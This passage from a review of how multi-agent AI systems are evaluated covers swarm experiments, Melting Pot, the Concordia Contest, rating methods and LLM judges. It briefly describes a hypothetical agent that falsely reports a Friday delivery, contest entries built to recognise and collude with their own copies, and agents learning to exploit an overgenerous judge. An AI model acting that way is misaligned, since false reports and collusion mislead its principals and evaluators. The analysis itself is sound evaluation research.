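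Naming-game groups nearly always reach a consensus however large they are, which seems to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that the majority force is weaker in larger groups. But an agent in the naming game never sees more than five past meetings, so its prompt stays the same length as the group grows, whereas the list in De Marzo and colleagues' prompts grows with the group. The models did no worse at counting entries in longer lists, so the weaker majority force does not seem to come from trouble reading them.

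Agents have also picked up shared habits outside designed tests. In summer 2026, agents run by OpenAI coordinated over a public wiki that they used as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026, *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*) found that the agents largely copied the names and wording they could see there.

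### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

A large team has to get work done, which takes more than the single choice needed to agree on a letter. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

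| Claude Mythos Preview | Coordinated swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core directories |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories. The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. If only flaws in the core directories are counted, the swarm's rate falls to about five, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that measure.

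Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed. Members of the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped them, but they were also free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. An experimenter could separate these effects by running 45 agents with the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum.

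Searching for flaws also suits a large team because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another agent's work. In a second experiment, the agents depended much more on each other's work.

### Building a game without getting in each other's way

Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. The teams used Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview. Some had only a general instruction to form teams, some had suggested roles such as artistic direction and play testing, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. These arrangements made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for people to play.

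Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. The merge rate is the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that had become part of the main version by the end. Code sharing measures how far agents worked on the same files. For each file that an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated the proportion that others had written. It then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote all of one file and half of another. The proportions written by others are 0 and 0.5, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, so its score is

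(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.17

An agent that never touches other agents' files scores 0, and one that mostly makes small changes to them scores close to 1. Anthropic reports the median agent's score for each team.

Merge rates fell as teams grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, but most of these agents worked almost entirely in their own files, so their changes had little to conflict with. A high merge rate alone therefore doesn't show coordination, since 80 agents that each wrote a separate program and never looked at the others could merge every request. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively high level of code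 sharing.

Low code sharing is not necessarily a fault, since human programmers also divide large projects into parts so they can work without interfering with each other. The division succeeds if the parts work together when the whole program runs, which neither measure tests. Since every team produced a bad game, the experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to better software.

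### When copies all do the same thing

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which produces realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could talk to each other.

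Agents built on the same model, with the same scaffold and nearly the same history, tend to make the same choice. This hurt the copies that Ballestero and colleagues studied when the task required different answers. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Many had the same idea of running a program that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often was a reasonable way for each agent to get ahead of the others, but it was useless once they all did it.

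Similar agents also provide less protection against mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a given kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies that always miss the same errors, all three miss it 10% of the time, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but cautions that this depends on the model's willingness to cooperate. A little randomness might also help, as it does on shared networks, where computers often wait a random time before retrying so that they don't keep colliding. Deployed agents will probably differ from one another more than those in Anthropic's experiments, because they will have different histories and often different underlying models. The 2.4 million requests show how bad the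 problem can get, but they came from a single run, which isn't enough to estimate how often it would happen.

### A town where wages and prices hardly moved

In a market, prices can coordinate people who never talk to each other. A busy café can raise its prices, or raise wages to attract more staff, and others can respond to the change without knowing its cause. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested whether this happens in a simulated town of 100 agents, modelled on a lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents work, shop and talk, and those who own businesses can set prices and wages. The program accounts for every rupee, so the researchers could follow money through the town.

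They compared two-week runs in which tourists arrived at different rates. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue for each of those businesses (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
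| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | no significant change |

About 96% of economic actions succeeded. Revenue rose because more businesses made sales and each of them sold more. But almost none of the extra revenue reached the workers, and wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Only about a dozen of the 3,981 menu items ever changed price.

Money that went directly to agents didn't circulate either. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, the agents still held 96.7% of it at the end of the two weeks. By two estimates they spent only 3–4%, while studies typically find that human households spend 20–50% of such a windfall.

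These results don't show that the agents failed to understand the market. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design made prices partly sticky, and that agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. The town also has 762 businesses and only 100 agents, so many menus probably had no agent who could change them. Two weeks is also short, since a real café might not raise wages that quickly. The researchers propose reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but have not tested this.

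After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 after 26 weeks, in the only run that lasted that long. An experimenter who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that agents' relative wealth hardly changes. Replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and made agents move between wealth groups much more often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though that comparison had only six pairs of runs.

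The agents also kept trying to start conversations, but 97% of their invitations failed, usually because the researchers had limited how many conversations an agent could be in at once. Each time, the agent received a plain message explaining the problem. In one run this happened 3,894 times, and the agents never measurably shifted to other actions.

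## How can an agent be scored when its result depends on its partners?

A town's economy or a price war produces one result for a whole group. A developer choosing an agent usually wants to know how good that one agent is, and the answer can change with its partners. Suppose two agents, A and B, play the same bargaining game with two kinds of partner and earn these invented points:

| Partner | A earns | B earns |
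|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 8 | 6 |
| Exploiter | 2 | 5 |

Suppose agent A scores 8 points with a partner that cooperates and 2 with one that doesn't, while agent B scores 6 and 5. If a share *q* of the partners cooperate, A averages 2 + 6*q* points and B averages 5 + *q*, so A ranks first only when *q* is above 0.6. B leads by 5.5 to 5 when half the partners cooperate, but A leads by 6.8 to 5.8 when 80% do. Any single published average therefore depends on an assumed mix of partners, even when that mix isn't stated.

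Real models show the same effect. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a game of shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. An equal share is 2 units per round, which brings the pool to exactly 120 if all six players pay it. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played almost exactly this way and never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. The remaining Gemini agents still paid in the last round almost every time. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tend to pay slightly more than their share, could still reach the target with Qwen in one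 seat.

In discussing their benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues state that when agents' interests partly conflict in a game, evaluators can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents. Evaluators therefore have to choose that population deliberately.

### Separating the world from the partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method that the Concordia Contest later adopted. Melting Pot is a set of small two-dimensional games for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each test, called a scenario, combines a world and its rules (the substrate) with a background population of agents, which the designers train separately and the tested agents don't meet until the test.

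Keeping the game separate from the partners makes new tests easier to create. Each player is part of the others' environment, so a new set of partners creates a new problem in the same game. Leibo and colleagues got more than 80 scenarios from 21 substrates this way.

They explain what the scenarios should cover with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival cars, or will become so popular that they make up most of the traffic. Melting Pot tests both situations and adds a third:

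- **Visitor mode:** background players outnumber the tested agents, which have to notice the local conventions and fit in.
- **Resident mode:** the tested agents are the majority, and their way of cooperating has to survive a few strangers.
- **Universalization:** copies of a single tested agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

In each mode, the main score is the average reward of the tested agents alone:

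R̄ = (1/*m*) Σ E[Rᵢ]

where *m* is the number of tested agents, the sum runs over those agents only, and E averages over the policies that fill all the places. The score leaves out the background players, so an agent can raise it at their expense. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how much the background players earn and how evenly they share it.

The tests revealed weaknesses that training scores had not shown. Some agents, called "prosocial", had trained on the group's shared reward instead of their own. In versions of the stag hunt and of Bach or Stravinsky, they did about as well as selfish agents when they played with the agents they had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, two of the three prosocial types fell closer to the level of random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, where somebody has to clean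 a river so that everyone's berries will grow, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners in a familiar environment, which it calls a substrate. Agents may practise in the substrate without limit before the test, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the assumption that they know it. In the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues changed both the partners and the environment. Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new ones with different times, places, numbers of players and partners. All 14 came from the same five kinds of environment as the public scenarios, so an entrant who had prepared for haggling over fruit would face haggling again in the test.

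### Deciding in advance what counts as cooperation

The contest also needed a score that was comparable across worlds. Smith and colleagues built worlds in which an agent should do well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. In their formal protocol, the designers divide strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand, and the tested agent's score depends on what proportion of the population ends up cooperating. This avoids deciding whether one character's gain is worth more than another's loss. In the contest itself, however, the organisers scored each agent on its own results in the scenario, assuming that only skilled cooperators would do well.

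The method works only if designers can correctly label cooperation in advance. This is easy when friends are trying to meet at the same pub, but harder in the contest's labour world, where workers decide whether to strike for higher wages. A worker who strikes is cooperating with the other workers at the boss's expense. A designer who labels the strike "cooperative" favours the workers, just as one who scores sellers on their joint profit would favour a cartel.

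Whether cooperation leads to a good result also depends on the partners. The organisers included some uncooperative populations to see whether agents could protect themselves. An agent that keeps cooperating with those partners may deserve a low score, so a low score in the contest doesn't always mean that an agent was selfish.

### What the Concordia Contest found

The contest took place at NeurIPS 2024, and Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Before anyone competed, the organisers tagged each world with the skills they expected it to require.

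| World | The agents' problem | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Play games such as the stag hunt, with discussion before each decision | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub | Choose where to meet friends, when tastes differ and pubs may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information, social networks |
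| Haggling | Agree on a price for fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour | Strike, or keep working and earn today's wage | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

Every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and could call it only a limited number of times at each step. The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in a scenario. In one scenario the average approached 0.9. Only five entries clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". Most of the others did about as well as it did or significantly worse.

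The theoretical maximum may require partners to act in ways that no tested agent could bring about, so the score of 0.426 does not mean that agents achieved 43% of what a perfect agent could have. Melting Pot's designers partly address this problem by training an "exploiter" directly on each test scenario and using its score to estimate what is attainable with those partners. The estimate is rough because other agents sometimes beat the exploiter.

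The scenario tags for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. But with only five worlds, the effects of the tags are hard to separate. Coordination appears only in the pub world and following conventions only in the reality show, so either estimate could reflect something else that made that world difficult.

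Gemma 2 9B dates from mid-2024 and was small even then. The contest therefore ranks the scaffolds that teams built around an old model, and its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A scaffold that reminds a weak model of its goal may not help a stronger one. Several entrants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the final ones, a sign of overfitting.

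Some teams designed their agents around the test. One entry, Secret AIgent, tried to recognise copies of itself so that they could cooperate. Another, Sherlock, looked for likely colluders and switched strategy depending on whether it seemed to be a resident or a visitor. They finished 20th and 23rd in a list of 26 that included the baseline. A stronger model might recognise its copies more reliably, and its resident scores would then overstate how well it cooperates with other agents.

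### Turning results into ratings

A score of 0.5 might be excellent in one scenario and poor in another, so the organisers ranked the entries with Elo, a rating system designed for chess. Elo depends only on which entry did better in each comparison. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) distinguishes two sources of such comparisons. In agent-versus-agent tests, the agents play each other. In agent-versus-task tests, each agent attempts the same task separately, and an evaluator can count the higher score as a win.

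If agents *i* and *j* have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, Elo predicts that *i* will win with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each comparison, an agent's rating changes by K(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the agent's predicted chance of winning, and K is a constant, usually 16 or 32. Unexpected results therefore change the ratings most. Suppose K is 32 and two agents are rated 1600 and 1500, which gives the first a 64% predicted chance of winning. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 11.5 points and the other agent loses the same amount. If it loses, its rating falls by 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20.5 points and the other agent's rises by the same amount.

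A single number per agent works well when the agents differ mainly in overall skill. But an agent might do well against some rivals and badly against others. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one other and loses to the third. The Elo rating system gives all three the same rating, so it predicts that every match is even.

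An uneven cycle can be more misleading, because the ratings then seem to contain a clear order. Take three agents, X, Y and Z, with 100 comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | Wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 80–20 | 60 |
| Y against Z | 70–30 | 40 |
| Z against X | 60–40 | 20 |

The Elo ratings that best fit these results put X about 70 points above Y and Z, which are tied. Elo therefore predicts that X will beat Z 60% of the time, but Z actually wins 60% of their games, so a developer who chose X for its rating and deployed it against Z would see it lose more often than it won. Elo also predicts an even match between Y and Z, but Y wins 70% of those games.

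### Treating each test as a vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. An agent that beats every rival in a majority of the rankings is called a Condorcet winner. Many voting rules always put such an agent first, but Elo doesn't. In their example, three agents compete in five events. Agent C beats each of the others in three events, so it is the Condorcet winner. Agent A beats C in two events and B in four, so A and C have six wins each, and Elo rates them equally.

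The cycle of X, Y and Z has no Condorcet winner, so the rules have to settle it in other ways.

**Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. X, Y and Z each beat one rival, so they tie with one point each.

**Ranked Pairs** considers the results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts that X beats Y and that Y beats Z, then rejects Z's win over X, the narrowest of the three, because it would complete a cycle. The final order is X, Y, Z.

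**A maximal lottery** gives each agent a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are chosen so that an agent drawn at random from them would at least break even, on average, against any rival. Here they are 1/3 for X, 1/6 for Y and 1/2 for Z. Against X, for example, the draw produces Y one time in six, which loses by 60, and Z half the time, which wins by 20, so the average result is −10 + 10 = 0.

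Z comes last under Ranked Pairs, even though it has the largest share of the lottery. Copeland's tie and the divided lottery both show that something is unusual about these three agents, but a reader who sees only the Ranked Pairs order won't know about the cycle.

The rules also respond differently to near-copies, which are common when developers release several versions of a model. Suppose a second copy of Y enters and ties with the first. X now beats two rivals and has 2 Copeland points, each Y has 1.5, and Z has 1. The three-way tie has become a win for X, though the copy adds no new information about X. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries avoid this problem, but Elo does not. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, one agent beats another 90% of the time, but after ten copies of a third agent enter, Elo predicts only about 63%.

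Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because this method satisfies both Condorcet's condition and a second one, that if two separate sets of tests agree on a winner, combining them must not change it. No rule without randomness can satisfy both. Most of the practical evidence for voting rules comes from games played by people. The researchers took 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven players form and break alliances, ranked players on most of the games, and used the rankings to predict the order of finish in the rest. Copeland's method and two versions of approval voting predicted it better than Elo did, but Borda, another voting rule, predicted it worse.

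Voting rules ignore the size of a win, which is useful when scores from different worlds aren't comparable but discards information when they are. In the bargaining game at the start of this section, each cooperator would vote for A and each exploiter for B, so A would win the vote whenever most partners cooperate. But A earns more points on average only if more than 60% of partners cooperate. If 55% do, A wins the vote while B has the higher average. The rule for combining results can also decide which agent ranks first, but no rule removes the dependence on partners, because partners still affect the results being combined.

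### The leader that finished last

The contest's final shows how much an agent's result can depend on its partners. After the first round of tests, the top five entries and the baseline played with one another in a tournament.

| Entry | First-round Elo | Final Elo | Finalists beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 5 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 4 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
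| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 1 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 0 |
| megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 2 |

Megamind led the first round and beat all 25 other agents under Copeland scoring. Its scaffold chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. In the final, it had the lowest Elo rating of the six, below the baseline. The winner, which had placed fourth in the first round, tried to find common ground among the other agents while still pursuing its own profit.

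A change of partners is a plausible explanation, since an approach that works with the organisers' characters may fail with other strong entries. Chance may also have contributed, because only 26 Elo points separated the top five in the first round. With that gap, the leader would be expected to beat the fifth-placed entry just 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are this close.

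Copeland's method would not have prevented the upset, because megamind led the first round under that method too. It would have made the upset less severe, placing megamind fourth because it beat two finalists, including the baseline. An agent can have a low Elo rating despite such wins if they are narrow and its losses are heavy.

### Partners with a known best reply

One way to get a more absolute score is to pair the agent with partners whose behaviour is fixed. An experimenter can then calculate the best possible reply and measure how far the agent falls short, as Riemer and colleagues did in rock-paper-scissors.

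Huynh and colleagues computed the best reply to fixed partners in their shared-risk game. They placed one model with five scripted partners and checked all 59,049 sequences of ten moves that the model could make. If the partners always pay 4 units, they reach the target without help, so the best reply is to pay nothing. Paying nothing is also best if the partners never pay, because one player can't reach the target alone. If they always pay their fair share, the best reply is to pay nothing when a catastrophe is less likely than not, and exactly the fair share when it is more likely.

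The five models were Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They played 1,000 of these games in total and found the best reply in 186. In all 186, the best reply was the fair share, which most of the models tend to pay anyway, so they seem to have found the best reply only when it matched their habit.

The comparison is a little harsh, since nobody told the models that their partners followed a script, and a sensible player might contribute at first to see how the others respond. Huynh and colleagues therefore also measured how much each model contributed after the outcome was certain. With partners who always contributed 4, Grok 4.20 added an average of 16.2 units after the pool was full, Qwen3-235B added 8.1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 added 1.1. The other two models added nothing. Some of the waste may have been due to bad arithmetic, because the game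 didn't display the running total.

The calculation can also distinguish between agents with the same success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target every time when playing with copies of themselves. Gemini agents kept an average of 20 of their 40 units, while Grok agents kept only 5 because they contributed more than the target required.

Scripted partners make a score exact and repeatable, and the score won't change when a new model comes out. But the test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to script. A model that responds perfectly to partners who always pay 4 may still fail with a partner who pays for nine rounds and then stops.

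### Inferring separate abilities

A low score doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent might fail to arrange a meeting at the pub because it can't persuade anyone, forgets which pub is closed, or can't predict where the others will go. If the same agent does well in other tasks that require persuasion and memory, the third explanation becomes more likely. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of reasoning into a statistical method called a measurement layout.

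The evaluator first describes each task by its demands, then writes down how abilities and demands combine to produce success. Burden and colleagues' simplest example is an agent that has to find a reward in a three-dimensional arena. Leaving out some details, its chance of success is

P = σ(navigation ability − distance) × σ(visual ability − smallness)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when ability exactly matches demand. The two parts are multiplied because an agent needs both: good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward.

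An agent with a navigation ability of 4 and a visual ability of 1, on an illustrative scale, has a 64% chance (0.88 × 0.73) of reaching a large reward (smallness 0) at distance 2. Its chance of reaching a tiny reward (smallness 3) right beside it is 12% (0.98 × 0.12). The evaluator sees only the successes and failures and infers the abilities from them. An agent that reaches large, distant rewards but misses small ones nearby probably has poor vision. Software estimates the abilities from all the tasks at once and attaches a margin of uncertainty to each estimate. It can also allow for biases, such as a preference for turning left, and for unexplained noise.

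To check the method, the researchers split into two teams. One invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer these traits from test results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did well with agents that had one specific weakness. But a measurement layout can only detect the causes that its designer included, and the team missed the "fraudsters", which used a shortcut such as going to where the reward was last visible. The theory-of-mind tests had the same difficulty with models that always name the place where an object started.

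A profile of this kind comes from only one agent's results, so unlike an Elo rating, it doesn't change when rivals enter or leave. In principle, it could also predict how the agent would do with a mix of partners it has never worked with, if the evaluator describes partners as part of the task's demands, for example by how often they cooperate.

Smith and colleagues used the contest's skill tags, the five worlds and the resident or visitor role as demands. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best entries from the baseline, and the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These profiles are tentative because the tags record only whether a skill is needed, not how much of it, and the researchers kept only those associated with lower scores. The layouts predicted new results about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning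 method. For some entries, none of the methods did better than guessing the entry's average score.

### What happens when the partners are replaced

Agents increasingly interact with other agents, and developers replace the models behind them every few months. A ranking can therefore go out of date even if the top-ranked agent hasn't changed.

In Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, models that score well become more common. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started second-best of the six models and ended second-worst, even though its behaviour stayed the same and only the proportions of its partners changed. Its rank probably fell because it had been earning points from partners that later became rare.

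Huynh and colleagues found that population size can change which model wins. They simulated players who copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game, Qwen3-235B dominated because whoever contributes least to the pool always keeps the most. When the catastrophe was 90% likely, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes its fair share, dominated except when the risk was low. The switch between the two happened with only seven or eight players in the population. Removing one of the five models from the simulation could also change which of the others won.

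A benchmark's designers can freeze the background population or update it. Freezing it keeps old and new scores comparable, but the population gradually becomes less like the partners agents meet in practice. The contest's results already have this problem, since an agent today is unlikely to meet many partners built on Gemma 2 9B. Leibo and colleagues planned to add newer agents to Melting Pot's background populations over time, which would keep the test relevant but make new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. Melting Pot's scale also makes scores hard to compare over time, because 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best agents tested so far, and a new best agent lowers the other agents' scores.

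Running a few old agents with the new partners would help, because it shows how much of a change in scores comes from the partners alone. Publishing results separately for each kind of partner would help more. Readers can use the table for agents A and B to work out which agent is better for any mix of cooperators and exploiters, which they couldn't do from a single average or rank.

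## Who can judge open-ended social behaviour?

Ranking agents requires a score for each episode. Code can count points in a game or check that five calendars show the same meeting, but it can't easily detect whether an agent was tactful or revealed something it should have kept private. Researchers therefore also use milestones, human raters and language-model judges, which can give the same conversation different scores.

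### One negotiation, four verdicts

In a hypothetical negotiation, a café owner's agent has to buy 20 chairs for at most $800, delivered by Friday, without revealing the price limit. The supplier's agent opens at $1,000. The café's agent replies that it can't go above $800, the supplier's agent comes down to $790, and they agree on Friday delivery. The café's agent then fills in the order form but leaves the delivery date at its default, the following Tuesday. It thanks the supplier warmly and tells the owner that the chairs will arrive on Friday.

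| Method | What it examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| End state checked by code | The order: 20 chairs, $790, Tuesday | Failure |
| Milestones | Offers exchanged, price agreed, date agreed, correct order placed | 3 out of 4 |
| Two human raters | The conversation | 8 and 4 out of 10 |
| Model judge | The conversation and the report to the owner | 9 out of 10 |

The code correctly detects that the chairs will be late. But it would also fail an agent that never reached a deal, and it would have recorded a success here if its designer had checked only the price and quantity. The milestones show how far the agent got. One human rater saw a friendly deal within budget, and the other marked the agent down for revealing its limit. Neither rater could see the order form. The model judge treated the agent's report as accurate.

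### Ranking believable answers

Human opinion is the natural measure for some questions, such as whether an agent is believable. To test this in Smallville, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after the two-day run, asking, for example, what they would do if their breakfast were burning. Then 100 people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by believability. One set came from the full scaffold, three came from versions that could not use some or all of the agent's memory, and one came from a crowdworker who had watched the same replay and answered in the character's voice.

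The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The full scaffold scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflections and 25.6 without reflections or plans. The crowdworkers scored 23.0 and the version with no memory at all scored 21.2, which was not a significant difference. This is good evidence that each part of the memory made the answers more believable. It doesn't show that the agents were more believable than people can be, since the crowdworkers served only as a basic standard.

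A believable answer can also be false. Isabella told the interviewers that Sam, a candidate for mayor, would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Park and colleagues therefore measured how far news of her party had spread by searching each agent's memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news, rather than relying on what the agent said. They found such a conversation for every agent that claimed to know.

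### Seven scores for one conversation

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives two agents characters, a shared scene and private goals. One might want to sell a chair for $90 while the other wants to pay $80. They talk and act for up to 20 turns. GPT-4 then scores each agent on seven dimensions, because a single rating can't show that an agent got a good price but leaked its budget. To check these scores, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 200 episodes on the same scales.

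| Dimension | Range | Correlation between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Effect on the relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| Gaining new knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

These correlations are for characters played by language models. When people played the characters, GPT-4's scores for goals still correlated strongly with the raters' scores (0.78), but the correlation fell to 0.34 for financial benefit and 0.27 for believability.

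GPT-4 would therefore be a reasonable judge of whether the café's agent achieved its goal, at least if the conversation showed the outcome, but a poor judge of whether it kept its budget secret. The correlation for secrets may be low partly because the models' average scores all lay between −0.07 and −0.14, and correlations tend to be low when scores barely vary. But GPT-4 also rated agents more generously than people did, especially on secrets and social rules. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because a judge that always gave two points too many would still correlate perfectly with the human raters.

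The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven dimensions (*SOTOPIA-π*, 2024). Models hardly differed on secrets and social rules, so those dimensions had almost no effect on the ranking. GPT-4 led the weakest model, MPT-30B, by about 1.4 points overall, and two-thirds of that lead came from goals and believability. GPT-4 had also helped write the characters and scenarios and was judging itself, although the researchers report a similar trend in human ratings.

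Reading the conversations explained some of the scores. On 20 especially hard tasks, people talking to each other averaged 6.15 for achieving their goals, compared with 4.85 for GPT-4 talking to people. When GPT-4 was a buyer with a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly that, so any concession took it over the target. People opened at around $400.

SOTOPIA is still widely used, and *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls it the most authoritative benchmark in its field. *SOTOPIA-π* used GPT-4's ratings to train agents, with human ratings as a check. Errors in a judge's ratings matter more in training than in evaluation, because an agent can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

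### Who gets credit for a milestone?

Milestones give partial credit, which helps when most teams fail. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, used them in six kinds of task, including writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, bargaining, and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden killers. A language model follows each run and decides which milestones the team has reached and which agents contributed, so this method also depends on a model judge. The team's score is

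KPI = (1/*NM*) Σ *n*ⱼ

where *N* is the number of agents, *M* is the number of milestones and *n*ⱼ is the number of milestones to which agent *j* contributed.

Suppose three agents face three milestones. The score is 3/9, or 33%, whether each agent completes one milestone or one agent completes all three alone. It reaches 100% only if all three agents contribute to every milestone. The formula therefore rewards shared involvement, even when dividing the work would be more sensible. It also affects comparisons between team sizes. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they increased the number of agents from one to seven, and attribute this to the complexity of working together. But if each milestone had exactly one contributor, a team of *N* agents that reached every milestone would score 1/*N*, so the score would fall even if larger teams worked just as well.

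A model also rates the agents' communication and planning on a five-point scale. The coordination score, which is separate from the task score, is the average of these two ratings multiplied by 20. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models (75.0) and the lowest task score (0.21). GPT-4o mini had a lower coordination score (61.5) but a task score of 33.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that good coordination can't make up for a model's inability to do the task. Alternatively, the judge may have given high marks to messages that sounded well organised but achieved nothing.

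The human check can't rule this out, because it covered only Werewolf. Pairs of annotators rated 60 games, and their average scores were mostly close to the judge's. The largest gap in communication scores was 0.61 points, for GPT-4o mini, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 0.38. People rated GPT-4o mini's communication almost a point above Llama 3.1 8B's, but the judge gave both exactly 3, so a judge whose scores are close to people's on average can still miss a difference between two agents.

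### Agreement beyond chance

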